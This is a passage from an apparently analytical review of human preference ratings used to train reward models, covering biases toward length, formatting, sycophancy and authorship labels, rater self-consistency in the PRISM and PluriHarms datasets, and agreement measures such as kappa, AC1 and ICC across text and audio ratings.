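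When visitors to the French site voted after a single question, an extra standard deviation of bold text raised a response's odds of winning by 15.8%, compared with 3.1% after two or more questions. The effect of vocabulary variety, which a visitor can notice only by reading, hardly changed. Perhaps people who stay for a longer conversation read more and depend less on what stands out at a glance. But visitors choose whether to continue, and those who do may differ in their questions or tastes. *compar:IA* (2026), the site operators' description of the data, warns that some visitors may vote without reading carefully and rely on length, tone or formatting instead.

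Reward models trained on human choices often favour lists too, and *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) suggests they may have learned this from the responses annotators preferred.

### A liking for detail or a shortcut

Preferring a longer answer can be reasonable, and some people know that they do. Chen and colleagues looked at the comments participants wrote after each conversation. Those who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, even when the request came from an earlier conversation, and those who asked for more detail gave it more weight. This suggests that participants' preferences about length were at least partly deliberate.

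The French votes also suggest that length matters most when answers are too short. Among answers of below-median length, an extra standard deviation of length raised the odds of winning by 44.6%, compared with 6.3% among longer answers. Similarly, Hosking and colleagues found that their raters preferred longer responses until the text began to repeat itself.

A sharper test is to make the worse response the longer one. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with practising lawyers. They had Claude Opus 4.6 produce legal work at three levels of quality by asking for more or less depth, precision and nuance. The better version was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs, and lawyers preferred the better version 66.9% of the time. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 pairs again, with the "excellent" document unchanged but the weaker one regenerated to reverse the difference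 in length. If the excellent document had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,000, the replacement's target length was 2,000.

The excellent document's win rate in these pairs fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. Yang and colleagues split the result with a simple model, in which $Q$ is the advantage from quality and $L$ the advantage from length:

$$0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L \qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Solving the two equations gives an $L$ of 13.3 percentage points and a $Q$ of 7.0. The excellent document would win about 57% of the time if both were the same length. By this estimate, length accounts for about two thirds of the original advantage, with a margin of error from roughly 44% to 94%.

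The model assumes that the rewriting changed only the length, which is doubtful. A longer legal memo has room for more issues, even if the instructions ask for mediocre work, so the new version may have been better. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate a bias towards length from a preference for substance.

The short comparison times make it hard to rule out skimming. The median comparison took 1.92 minutes, and in half the pairs the documents differed in length by almost 600 words or more. The lawyers saw the same three documents in three pairings, so they could carry over what they had read, but that still comes to only about six minutes for three pieces of legal work. They chose the better document in 64.0% of the pairs with the smallest length gaps and 65.7% of those with the largest, so they may have responded to which document was longer without much regard for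 how much longer it was.

Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether adjusting the French leaderboard brings it closer to an independent measure of ability, as it should if length and formatting only distort the votes. They compared rankings of 38 models with the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The correlation was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.635 after also adjusting for length and wording. The drop for formatting is well within the margin of error, so that adjustment may remove about as much useful information as bias. But benchmarks do not measure everything users want, so a ranking can move away from them for good reasons.

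*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) examined responses to clinical cases and found that preferred responses were systematically longer than rejected ones, and that preference was negatively associated with the qualities most important for safety.

Researchers could easily isolate the effect of formatting by showing different raters the same wording with and without bold text. Length is harder to isolate because any added sentence says something, but they could pad an answer with restatements of its own points. Raters who skip the ends of responses, as those observed by de Langis and colleagues did, might well give credit for padding they never read.

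The evidence on tone is stronger than the evidence on length. It is reasonable for raters to like confident prose, but that doesn't justify overlooking false statements in it.

### Agreement with the user

People also favour sycophantic responses, meaning those that agree with them or flatter them. In two experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic responses 9% higher in quality than others, both in a hypothetical exchange and in a live one.

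In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then picked the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic assistant was picked 54.6% of the time, compared with 33% for an even split. Those who picked it were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

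Some of the effect may come from a dislike of being contradicted. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated an "objective" version of an assistant as less respectful than the standard version and two sycophantic versions.

Closer reading might not change any of this, since the participants had followed the conversation and knew what they liked about it. The effect probably matters most when people rate replies to their own messages, as they do on public arenas, because a contractor who judges replies to a stranger has less of a stake in whether the assistant agrees.

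### Experts and fact-checking aids

The lawyers recruited by Yang and colleagues had a median of ten years' experience, so expertise does not eliminate the preference for length. Expertise may reduce that preference, but the study could not test this because no laypeople judged the same documents.

Fact-checking aids address the effort of finding errors more directly. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked 475 crowdworkers to decide whether single sentences from responses by Google's Gemini were accurate, using web searches if they wished. They got 75.1% right and checked about 25 sentences an hour, or more than two minutes for each. Hosking's raters had not much longer for two whole responses, which makes their low detection rate less surprising.

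An AI fact-checker was more accurate than the crowdworkers, at 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it got 60.5% right, while a majority vote of the raters got 71.3%. Jain and colleagues tried ten ways of showing the AI's work to people rating these sentences. Search results and quoted evidence helped. When the display also gave the AI's verdict and confidence, raters tended to follow the verdict even when it was wrong. Overall accuracy was highest, at 91.3%, when the AI rated the sentences it was confident about and people who could see the evidence rated the rest.

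As raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the displays that pushed a verdict made their judgments worse. Jain and colleagues did not vary the tone of the sentences, so it is unclear whether such aids would close the gap between cautious and assertive text. They would probably narrow it, because a rater who can see a source doesn't need to rely on how sure the writer sounds.

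### Who raters think wrote the text

Hosking and colleagues included human-written reference texts among their 900 responses. Raters who judged only overall quality gave the references an average of 3.62 out of 5, third among five sources and behind two of the language models. Raters who had first checked for errors gave them 3.50, the lowest of the five by 0.01. The paper's appendix says the references scored lowest, which is true only of this second set of scores.

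Prejudice about authorship can't explain either result, because the instructions presented every text as a chatbot's response. Raters may have liked the references less because they were written for shop pages and how-to websites, not as replies to a request. To isolate the effect of authorship, researchers have to keep the text the same and change only what readers believe about its source.

*Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2024) tested how authorship labels affect raters' preferences, using rephrased passages, news summaries and persuasive writing. Raters could not tell the human texts from the AI ones without labels. When the texts were labelled, they favoured those marked "Human Generated" by a preference score of more than 30%, even when the researchers swapped the labels.

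*The human-authorship halo* (2025) reports a similar shift. Participants chose which of two passages better matched a literary style, and without labels they picked the AI's passage 55.3% of the time. Labels shifted their choices towards the human author. The original labels named GPT-4 and the French writer Raymond Queneau, whose fame might have caused the shift, but it was about as large when the labels were just "AI-authored" and "Human-authored".

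Accurate labels showing how a text was written can change which texts raters score highest. In *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024), articles with AI-generated content made up 63.6% of the top-rated tenth when raters did not know how the articles had been written, and 24.5% when they did.

Not every experiment finds such a penalty. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, gave each of 254 people one of two very short stories, labelled as human-written, as AI-written or not at all. The labels had no reliable overall effect on ratings of creativity, enjoyment or originality, or on willingness to recommend the story. Participants did think the stories labelled as human-written had taken far longer to write, and those who liked AI in general were more willing to recommend a story labelled as AI-written. Each participant read only one story,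 and a label may matter more when a reader sees "human" and "AI" side by side and has to choose.

### What hiding the author leaves in place

Preference data for reward models seldom come with such authorship labels. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that Chatbot Arena reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a model's reputation can't sway the voter. Compar:IA does the same. Hiding the names rules out labelling effects, but tone, length, formatting and agreement with the user are part of the text and influence raters just as much when they don't know who wrote it.

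Raters who aren't told who wrote a text can still guess. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reanalyses an experiment in which 230 people rated poems by famous poets and by ChatGPT without knowing which was which, and said after each one whether they thought a human had written it. It reports that people who loved the AI-generated poems tended to think a human had written them. Liking a poem may have led participants to think it was human, or thinking it was human may have led them to like it. They gave their ratings first, but they knew that the study was about authorship and may have been guessing as they read.

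A rater who dislikes machine-written text but assumes that a model wrote both responses would lower both scores equally, so the dislike would have little effect on which response they prefer. But if one response has more stock phrases or heavier formatting, the rater may penalise these as signs of AI, which would partly offset the usual advantage of formatted text.

Raters can also notice dialect and non-native phrasing when the author's name is hidden. Hosking and colleagues cite speech research that found listeners consider non-native speakers less credible and rank British accents by prestige. They knew of no work on how such judgements affect the evaluation of language models, and none of the experiments above varied the dialect of a response. The findings on speech may not carry over to text, where readers see spelling, grammar and word choice but don't hear a voice.

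A test could show raters the same advice in standard American English, in Indian English and with the small mistakes of a fluent second-language writer, then ask them to flag factual errors as well as choose the response they prefer. The raters would need to have mixed backgrounds, because people with the same background may share a prejudice about language. Hosking and colleagues recruited only native English speakers.

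## How far raters differ: repeated judgements in PRISM and PluriHarms

Tone and length sway raters as a group, but a group average doesn't show how consistent each rater is. Researchers can check this by finding cases where one rater judged the same thing twice. If someone scores an answer 80 the first time and 30 the second, at least one of those scores is a poor guide to what they think. How closely a rater's repeated judgements agree is called self-consistency, and researchers can measure it without knowing which judgement is right.

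Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for such cases. In PRISM, the collection of rated conversations that Chen and colleagues used to study length, participants scored models' answers from 1 to 100. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) reports that participants had no guidelines on what makes a good response, and that each rating carries a pseudonymous ID linking it to the rater. For the other dataset, *PluriHarms* (2026), Li, Mire and colleagues had 100 crowdworkers in the United States score 150 prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100 (most harmful). Raters had to imagine that an AI assistant gave each prompt a helpful and accurate answer. PluriHarms contains no responses, so it bears on reward models only indirectly.

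### Counting contradictions

To find repetitions, Ghafouri and colleagues turned each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and computed how similar the embeddings were. Identical texts have a similarity of 1. In PRISM, two prompts from the same rater counted as a pair if their similarity was at least 0.9. Raters in PluriHarms never saw the same prompt twice, so the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.7 for that dataset. They called a pair inconsistent when the rater's two scores differed by at least 15 points.

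The 15-point threshold is a convention, justified as roughly one standard deviation of the shifts between a rater's repeated scores. A rater who picked scores uniformly at random would produce gaps that large about 72% of the time.

| | Pairs compared | Gaps of 15 points or more | Median rate per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 (19.9%) | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (35.7%) | 36.7% |

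The two rates nearly match for PluriHarms but not for PRISM. The PRISM gap can't be explained by comparing a median over raters with a pooled rate, which can differ when a few people supply most of the pairs. Only about 27% of the PRISM raters in the first count had any inconsistent pair, so the median rater's rate in that count would be zero.

The 56.4% must come from a different set of pairs. In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues repeat the PRISM count with a much wider pool. At the same similarity threshold of 0.9, the pool contains 43,933 pairs, of which 24,138 (54.9%) have a gap of at least 15 points. That pooled rate is close to the median.

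Ghafouri and colleagues don't explain where the additional pairs come from, but most are probably different answers to the same prompt. Each of PRISM's 8,011 conversations opened with up to four models' answers to the same message, and the participant scored them all. Four answers make six pairs, so these openings could produce up to about 48,000 pairs, somewhat more than the wider pool holds. If so, the 56.4% mostly measures how often raters scored two different answers at least 15 points apart. Raters are supposed to tell answers apart, so it would be a mistake to read this figure as a rate of self-contradiction. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that PRISM's rate is higher because judging a conversation involves more considerations than judging harm. That may be true, but it isn't needed to explain the gap.

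Even the smaller count has this problem. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, only 65 had identical responses, and only 44 of those also came from the same model. In the other 71 pairs, the rater may have liked one answer better. Ghafouri and colleagues do not report how many of the 683 pairs were exact repeats, so we can't calculate how often PRISM raters contradicted themselves on them. The rate would be 6% if all 683 were exact repeats and 44% if only 100 were.

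### Exact repeats in PRISM

The 44 exact repeats have gaps of 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35. The average is still 33 when each rater counts equally, so a few prolific raters don't explain the size of the gaps. In the most striking case, a rater wrote "Hello" three times, got the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" each time, and gave it scores of 10, 50 and 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases using two ideas from the social sciences. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that when survey researchers asked people the same policy question months apart, many gave answers almost unrelated to their earlier ones. He concluded that these people had no opinion and answered anyway, and he called such answers non-attitudes. Later researchers attributed them to a wish to cooperate or to avoid seeming ignorant. Psychologists who study decisions describe something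 milder, the constructed preference, which is a judgement that a person forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. Those considerations may differ the next time.

| Cause assigned | Cases | Example | Scores from one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | The greeting | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A non-committal reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
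| Measurement artifact, such as not reading | 4 | The model repeats the user's question word for word | 47, 1 |
| Real but unsettled opinion | 1 | The model agrees with a remark about insurrection | 63, 85 |

Non-attitudes make up 25 of the 44 cases (57%). The sample included only repeats whose scores were far apart, so Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot estimate how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole. The sample is also small enough for one person to affect the percentage. The rater who greeted the model gave three scores, which form three pairs, and so probably accounts for three of the 25 non-attitudes.

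The causes are interpretations. The researchers asked whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about the content, and decided that nobody could about a greeting. But PRISM raters had a 100-point scale and no instructions on what score a good answer deserves. A rater who always thinks the greeting is fine could score it 50 one day because it is unremarkable, and 100 another day because nothing is wrong with it. Their opinion would be stable even though their use of the scale varied. The score of 10 is harder to explain this way.

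It is also unclear how much time passed between the ratings. One repeated reply mentions useful tips on investing the user's money. A model seldom writes such a specific sentence in exactly the same words in two separate conversations, so the two copies may have appeared side by side as alternative answers. The rater scored them 50 points apart, perhaps because they felt obliged to pick a winner.

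For a reward model trained on preference pairs, a shift in scores matters only when it changes which response scores higher. If two greetings are equally good and raters with no opinion choose between them at random, the margin correctly stays near zero. Non-attitudes do more damage when these raters choose by a visible feature, such as length or a friendly tone, because their choices are then no longer random. Constructed preferences are a greater concern for the same reason, since whatever stands out on the screen can sway a rater's judgement and may sway many raters in the same direction.

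### Reworded requests in PluriHarms

PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so the comparison depends on whether two similar prompts ask for the same thing. This is doubtful because of how Li and colleagues built the dataset. They had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, write eleven versions of each of several thousand requests, in steps from completely benign to unambiguously harmful. A selection algorithm then kept 150 prompts, with at most two from the same original request. Two prompts on the same subject are therefore likely to be versions of one request that were written to differ in harm.

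The 673 comparisons come from only seven pairs of prompts that passed the similarity threshold of 0.7, each judged by up to 100 raters. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of the seven pairs differ in a way that should affect the score. In one of these pairs, a user asks either how a named school records and shares grades or what personal details it keeps on its pupils. Raters gave these prompts average scores of 28 and 51. A rater who scored the second prompt 23 points higher was making a sensible distinction, but that gap still counts towards the 240 in the table. About 106 of the 240 gaps are of this kind, larger than 15 points and in the direction the researchers expected. Another 31 go in the opposite direction. In one of those, a rater gave 100 to a prompt about children tormenting a stray cat and 6 to a more graphic version.

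The remaining three pairs are the better test because the researchers considered the requests equivalent. They applied a stricter limit of 30 points to these pairs.

| Subject of both prompts | Average scores | Raters with a gap of more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in a closed-source app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
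| Manipulating a nuclear reactor | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Across the three pairs, 16.7% of comparisons had a gap of more than 30 points. In the most extreme case, a rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues read this as a constructed preference, in which the rater reacted to the wording and not to what the user wanted.

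The reactor pair is weaker evidence than it looks. The average fell by 15 points between the two versions, so raters as a group found the first one worse. The phrase "ignoring alarms" may have swayed them, which would be a shared effect of wording, or they may have seen a real difference between sabotage and reckless operation. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and nobody independently checked that decision.

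The prompts about the app are stronger evidence of unsteady judgement. Their average scores are almost the same, but more than a fifth of raters moved by over 30 points between them, so the increases and decreases must have nearly cancelled out. Unsteady judgement could produce this pattern, but so could honest, opposite reactions to the two framings, one of which mentions a security researcher and the other a student. A follow-up survey doesn't resolve this. In it, 15 new participants rated two reworded pairs of harm prompts, and two people (about 13%) moved by 15 points or more.

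### Strict raters and steady raters

Ghafouri and colleagues next asked whether inconsistency changes the verdict on what is harmful. With only seven similar pairs they needed a broader measure, so they had three language models sort the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and kept the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater and each theme with at least five prompts, they then computed

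$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of the rater's scores}}$$

The random sets have as many prompts as the theme. A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts, while a ratio well below 1 means the rater gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme. Most raters averaged below 1, and they did not divide into a steady group and an erratic one.

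Raters with ratios below the median gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average than those above it. The correlation between a rater's average ratio and average harm score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this to mean that less consistent raters are more permissive, so counting everyone equally makes the combined verdict more lenient.

A less interesting explanation is that a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has no room to be inconsistent. The formula handles the simplest version of this. If all of a rater's scores lie between 95 and 100, the variance is small in both the numerator and the denominator, and the ratio comes out near 1, so the rater would not look especially consistent.

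But the ceiling can still distort the ratio when it affects some themes and not others. Suppose five prompts on one theme range from worrying to appalling. A strict rater scores them 90, 95, 100, 100 and 100, and a lenient rater scores them 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90. Half of the 150 prompts resemble these five. The other half are harmless, and both raters score them 10. The strict rater then averages 53.5 with a ratio of about 0.01, and the lenient rater averages 35 with a ratio of about 0.66. Neither has contradicted themselves, and the lenient rater has made the finer distinctions. The lenient rater's ratio is higher only because the strict rater's scores are bunched at the top of the scale.

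Ghafouri and colleagues report no analysis that compares raters with the same average score, so they haven't ruled this out. The measure also has a more basic weakness for PluriHarms, because prompts on the same theme differ in harm by design. A rater who notices the differences will have a higher ratio than one who gives every prompt about privacy a 70. Subtracting each prompt's average score before computing the variance could remedy this, since only departures from the average would then count. Until someone does this, the correlation of −0.65 is good evidence that strict and lenient raters use the scale differently, but weak evidence that lenient raters are less reliable.

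Filtering out the less consistent raters also changes fewer majority verdicts than the main text reports. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote, counting scores above 50 as harmful. The main text puts the share of verdicts that flip at 18.6%. In the appendix, 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%) changed when only the more consistent half voted, and another 11 changed when only the less consistent half voted. Together that is 28 verdicts, or 18.7%, so the main text's figure apparently combines the results of two opposite filters.

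Some of the 17 flips would probably occur with any split of the raters. Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline prompts, and with five votes a borderline verdict can easily change. Splitting the raters at random and counting the flips would show how many to expect by chance. The rest may come from the difference in strictness, since removing lenient raters causes more prompts to be judged harmful, whether or not those raters were careless. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting by such a measure would improve a reward model.

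### Is it only inattention?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue against attributing these inconsistencies to carelessness. They point out that Li and colleagues had already excluded the eight of 108 participants who failed any of three attention checks, which told them to choose a score within a given range. The remaining raters also separated obvious cases well, giving an average of 92 to three plainly harmful prompts and 7 to three plainly harmless ones. Ghafouri and colleagues reason that inattentive raters should have made mistakes on the obvious prompts too, not just on reworded pairs.

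This rules out raters who clicked blindly throughout, but not uneven attention. A rater who skims would correctly tell a question about car bombs from one about a CV, but would misjudge what someone wants to do with the boron in a reactor, which takes longer to work out. Hosking's raters similarly spotted mismatched responses but missed false statements. Three checks are also too few to catch occasional lapses. A rater who stops reading on 5% of prompts, and fails any check that falls on a lapse, still has an 86% chance of passing all three. Over 150 prompts, that rater would leave seven or eight unread, and a single lapse is enough to produce a gap of 100 points.

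Their other argument is about PRISM, where they classified all 18 inconsistencies on generic content as non-attitudes and most of those on value-laden content as constructed preferences. They say inattention would not follow the content so neatly. But they assigned these causes partly by the type of content. They had already decided that nobody could hold a preference about a greeting, so they were bound to classify inconsistencies about greetings as non-attitudes, and the pattern would look the same if every rater had merely been distracted.

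Ghafouri and colleagues tried to predict raters' inconsistency ratios in PluriHarms from age, sex, race, education, income, politics, religion, social media use, experience of online abuse and three psychological factors. None had a statistically significant effect. In PRISM, a few predictors reached significance, but their effects were too weak to be useful. A laboratory therefore could not screen out inconsistent raters by recruiting a particular kind of person.

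These traits do slightly affect how harmful people find the prompts. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher scores, while men and more educated or more liberal participants gave lower ones. Together the traits explained 2.3% of the variation in scores, or 6.9% when the researchers included interactions between them. Background therefore predicts a rater's opinions only weakly, and their steadiness even less.

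That doesn't rule out careless raters, because carelessness may be unrelated to age or income. The traits left some of the variation in the ratio unexplained. Differences between raters account for about 11% of that remainder, and differences between themes account for about 51%. By this measure, inconsistency depends much more on what people are judging than on who is judging it, so it would make little sense to look for a few bad raters and trust everyone else on every subject. Planted repeat items, which Ghafouri and colleagues recommend for 5 to 8% of each rater's work, would give a more direct measure than either dataset can.

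### When a few raters supply most of the labels

In PluriHarms every rater scored every prompt, so each contributed exactly 1% of the data. Over all turns of their conversations, PRISM participants scored about 49 responses each on average. Commercial projects often let people work as much as they like, so the shares can be far less equal. A standard way to express this is the effective number of raters,

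$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

where $s_i$ is rater $i$'s share of all labels. If 100 people contribute equally, each share is 0.01, the squares add up to 0.01, and the effective number is 100. If one person does everything, it is 1.

In the hypothetical project from the beginning, 90 raters label 20 pairs each and 10 label 500 each. Each of the 90 has a share of 0.0029, and each of the 10 has a share of 0.0735. The squared shares add up to 0.0548, almost all of it from the busy ten, and the effective number is 18. The 100 raters therefore provide about as much variety in individual habits as 18 equally active raters would.

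Suppose that raters differ in how strongly they favour bulleted answers, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The average over 100 equal contributors would typically differ from the population average by 1 point. With an effective number of 18, it would typically differ by 2.3 points. Buying more labels can make this worse. If the ten busiest raters double their output to 1,000 pairs each, the dataset grows from 6,800 labels to 11,800, but the effective number falls to 14. Capping the original dataset at 100 pairs per person would raise the effective number to 58 but remove 4,000 labels.

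The formula treats raters' habits as independent. If the ten busiest raters trained together or read the same advice on an online forum, their habits may be similar, which would make the real variety even lower than the formula's result. A laboratory needs rater IDs to compute even this optimistic figure. PRISM includes them, but a file that lists only chosen and rejected responses doesn't show whether the judgements came from 18 people or 1,800.

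Self-consistency offers no protection here, because a busy rater who always prefers the bulleted answer passes every repeat test.

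## What agreement shows: the same answers rated as text and as audio

A repeat test compares a rater with themselves, but it is more common to compare raters with each other, on the assumption that careful people will mostly reach the same verdict. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) shows one way this can mislead. One group of people read a set of chatbot responses and another group listened to the same responses. Averaged over about nine people, the ratings were fairly reliable in both groups, yet the groups preferred the same response in only 53 of 100 pairs.

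### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It is hard to compare between projects because people who guess also agree some of the time, and they agree more often when one answer is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 both correct for this with the formula

$$\text{coefficient} = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

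where $p_o$ is the raw agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Both equal 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance predicts. They differ in how they estimate chance:

$$p_e^{\text{kappa}} = \sum_q p_{1q}\,p_{2q} \qquad p_e^{\text{AC1}} = \frac{1}{Q-1}\sum_q \pi_q(1-\pi_q)$$

Here $p_{1q}$ and $p_{2q}$ are the shares of items to which the two raters give answer $q$, $\pi_q$ is their average, and $Q$ is the number of possible answers.

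Suppose two raters check 100 responses for factual errors, once in a batch where errors are common and once in a batch where they are rare.

| | Errors common | Errors rare |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters flag an error | 45 | 2 |
| Neither flags one | 45 | 88 |
| Only the first rater flags one | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second rater flags one | 5 | 5 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |
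| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

In the batch with rare errors, each rater flags 7 of the 100 responses. Two raters who each flagged 7% at random would agree on 87% of responses (0.93² + 0.07²), so by kappa's standard, 90% agreement is barely better than chance. Under AC1, chance agreement is only 13% (2 × 0.07 × 0.93).

*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls the low value "the Kappa paradox" and warns against using kappa's usual labels, such as "moderate" or "substantial", for AC1. The gap also appears in real data. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, two clinicians who agreed on at least 88% of diagnoses of one personality disorder had a kappa of 0.57 and an AC1 of 0.76.

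The low kappa is informative, though, for someone who wants to find errors. At least one rater flagged 12 of the responses with rare errors, and both flagged only 2 of those 12. The high AC1 comes mostly from responses in which neither rater saw an error. Hosking and colleagues reported AC1 values of 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors, so their raters may have agreed less about which responses contained errors than those values suggest.

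Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between raters on the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole dataset. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, which suits projects where each person sees only some of the items. The analyst chooses how to measure disagreement. For choices, any mismatch usually counts as 1. For scores, disagreement is usually the squared difference, so a gap of 80 points counts 256 times as much as a gap of 5.

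The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is another measure for scores. The version that Broukhim and colleagues use rests on a model set out in *Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement*:

$$x_{ij} = \mu + s_i + r_j + e_{ij}$$

Rater $j$'s score for response $i$ is the overall average $\mu$, plus how far the response lies above or below it ($s_i$), plus the rater's general generosity ($r_j$), plus everything else ($e_{ij}$). The ICC is the share of the total variance that comes from the responses. Averaging over $k$ raters shrinks the other two parts:

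$$\text{ICC}_k = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + (\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_e^2)/k}$$

Any influence that shifts all raters' scores together goes into $s_i$. If every rater adds five points for a confident tone, the formula attributes those points to the response, and the ICC may rise.

### Nine raters and one

Broukhim and colleagues took 100 prompts from PRISM, each with two responses, and converted the responses to speech. They made sure that a quarter of the pairs differed greatly in length. They recruited 106 people in the United States through Prolific and assigned each at random to text or audio. For each of 20 pairs, participants rated both responses on an unnumbered slider from 1 to 100, then chose a winner or declared a tie. Both groups saw the responses one after the other, and listeners had to play each one to the end at least once. After removing the 12 people who failed an attention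 check, the researchers had 8 to 10 ratings for each response.

The February 2026 abstract gives an ICC of about 0.80 with about nine raters for both audio and text. The later version of the paper gives 0.81 for audio and 0.74 for text, but the difference is not statistically significant.

The Spearman-Brown formula shows what such a value implies for a single rater. If one rater has reliability $R_1$, the average of $k$ raters has reliability

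$$R_k = \frac{k R_1}{1 + (k-1)R_1} \qquad \text{so} \qquad R_1 = \frac{R_k}{k - (k-1)R_k}$$

With $R_k$ at 0.80 and nine raters, $R_1$ is 0.80 / (9 − 6.4), or 0.31, which matches the value Broukhim and colleagues report for one listener. They report 0.24 for one reader, which means that about three quarters of the variance in a single reader's scores comes from something other than the response. At that level, it takes four readers to get above 0.5 and thirteen to reach 0.80.

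Most preference data record only which of two responses won, so it doesn't matter how generous a rater is overall. But a single rater's choices are still unreliable. Broukhim and colleagues found that one person's ratings gave the same winner as the full panel's for 61% of text prompts and 60% of audio prompts, where guessing would give about 50%. These figures are probably a little high, because the panel's ratings included that person's own.

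If a dataset like this one had a single label per pair, about four labels in ten would differ from what a panel of nine would choose. Many of those pairs are close, so the single rater isn't necessarily wrong, but a laboratory can't tell from one label whether a pair divides people.

### Reading and listening

Longer responses got higher ratings in both groups. An extra standard deviation of length added 4.9 points for readers and 3.5 for listeners. Broukhim and colleagues suggest the effect is smaller for listeners because they can't skim or see at a glance how long a response is. The difference is only just significant (p = 0.045), and it may depend on the voice. In a follow-up with three other voices on 30 of the prompts, the effect of length ranged from 1.8 to 6.7 points, compared with 5.3 for text on the same prompts. The voice with the largest effect was the fastest, at 200 words a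 minute, and people may mind a long answer less when it goes by quickly.

The 53% agreement between readers and listeners is weaker evidence than it seems. On a subset of 30 prompts, the researchers split each group at random into two halves. The halves chose the same winner only 54% of the time for readers and 56% for listeners. Half-panels have only four or five people, so full panels should agree more often, but some of the mismatch between readers and listeners must still be noise.

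The size of the rating gaps gives better evidence. Broukhim and colleagues compared a statistical model in which audio shifts every prompt's gap by the same amount with one in which the shift varies by prompt. The second model fitted much better (p < 0.001), with shifts that typically moved a gap by about 13 points in one direction or the other. The medium changed which response people preferred on particular prompts, but these changes roughly cancelled out, so there was no overall shift.

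Two of the largest reversals show how this can happen. In one, a user wanted something lighter to watch. One response gave a reasonable recommendation, then went on to invent more of the conversation. Readers rated it 68 and the other response 66, and one reader called the addition "extra junk". Listeners, who had to hear the whole addition, rated the first response 34 and the other 75.

In the other, a user asked for a six-month professional wrestling storyline. One response told a better story but broke off after crowning its champion at three months. Readers rated the complete response higher, by an average of 73 to 45, while listeners rated the unfinished one higher, by 90 to 73. A reader can check at a glance whether all six months are there, but this is harder after more than a minute of narration. Bocconi University's *when voice guides our choice* also reports that listeners find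 it harder than readers to keep comparative details in mind. Broukhim and colleagues picked these cases because they were extreme, and each average comes from only about nine people, so the cases illustrate the mechanism but don't show how common it is.

Both groups could be reliable because people rating in the same medium tend to notice and miss the same things. If every listener marks down a rambling ending and every reader skips over it, agreement is high in both groups. A reward model trained on the readers' labels would learn to penalize such endings very little, and nobody could detect the problem from an agreement coefficient computed on those readers' ratings.

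A low ICC can mislead too. In another follow-up, participants also heard the earlier conversation, with one voice playing both speakers. The single-rater ICC fell to 0.03, but the raters were not contradicting each other. Ten of the 22 had given nearly everything a similar score, which left almost no variance between responses. Among the faster half of the group, the ratings did not separate the responses at all. Some of these people had probably stopped paying attention, which could be seen from the timings and each person's range of scores but not from the low ICC alone.

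### Unanimous errors and careful disagreement

Raters can agree with one another and still be wrong. In a hypothetical case, five raters judge 100 pairs of responses. In 80 pairs, the better response is obvious from its opening lines. In the other 20, the more fluent response is worse because it has a serious error in its last paragraph. All five raters stop reading before the end, so they could agree on all 100 pairs and be wrong about 20.

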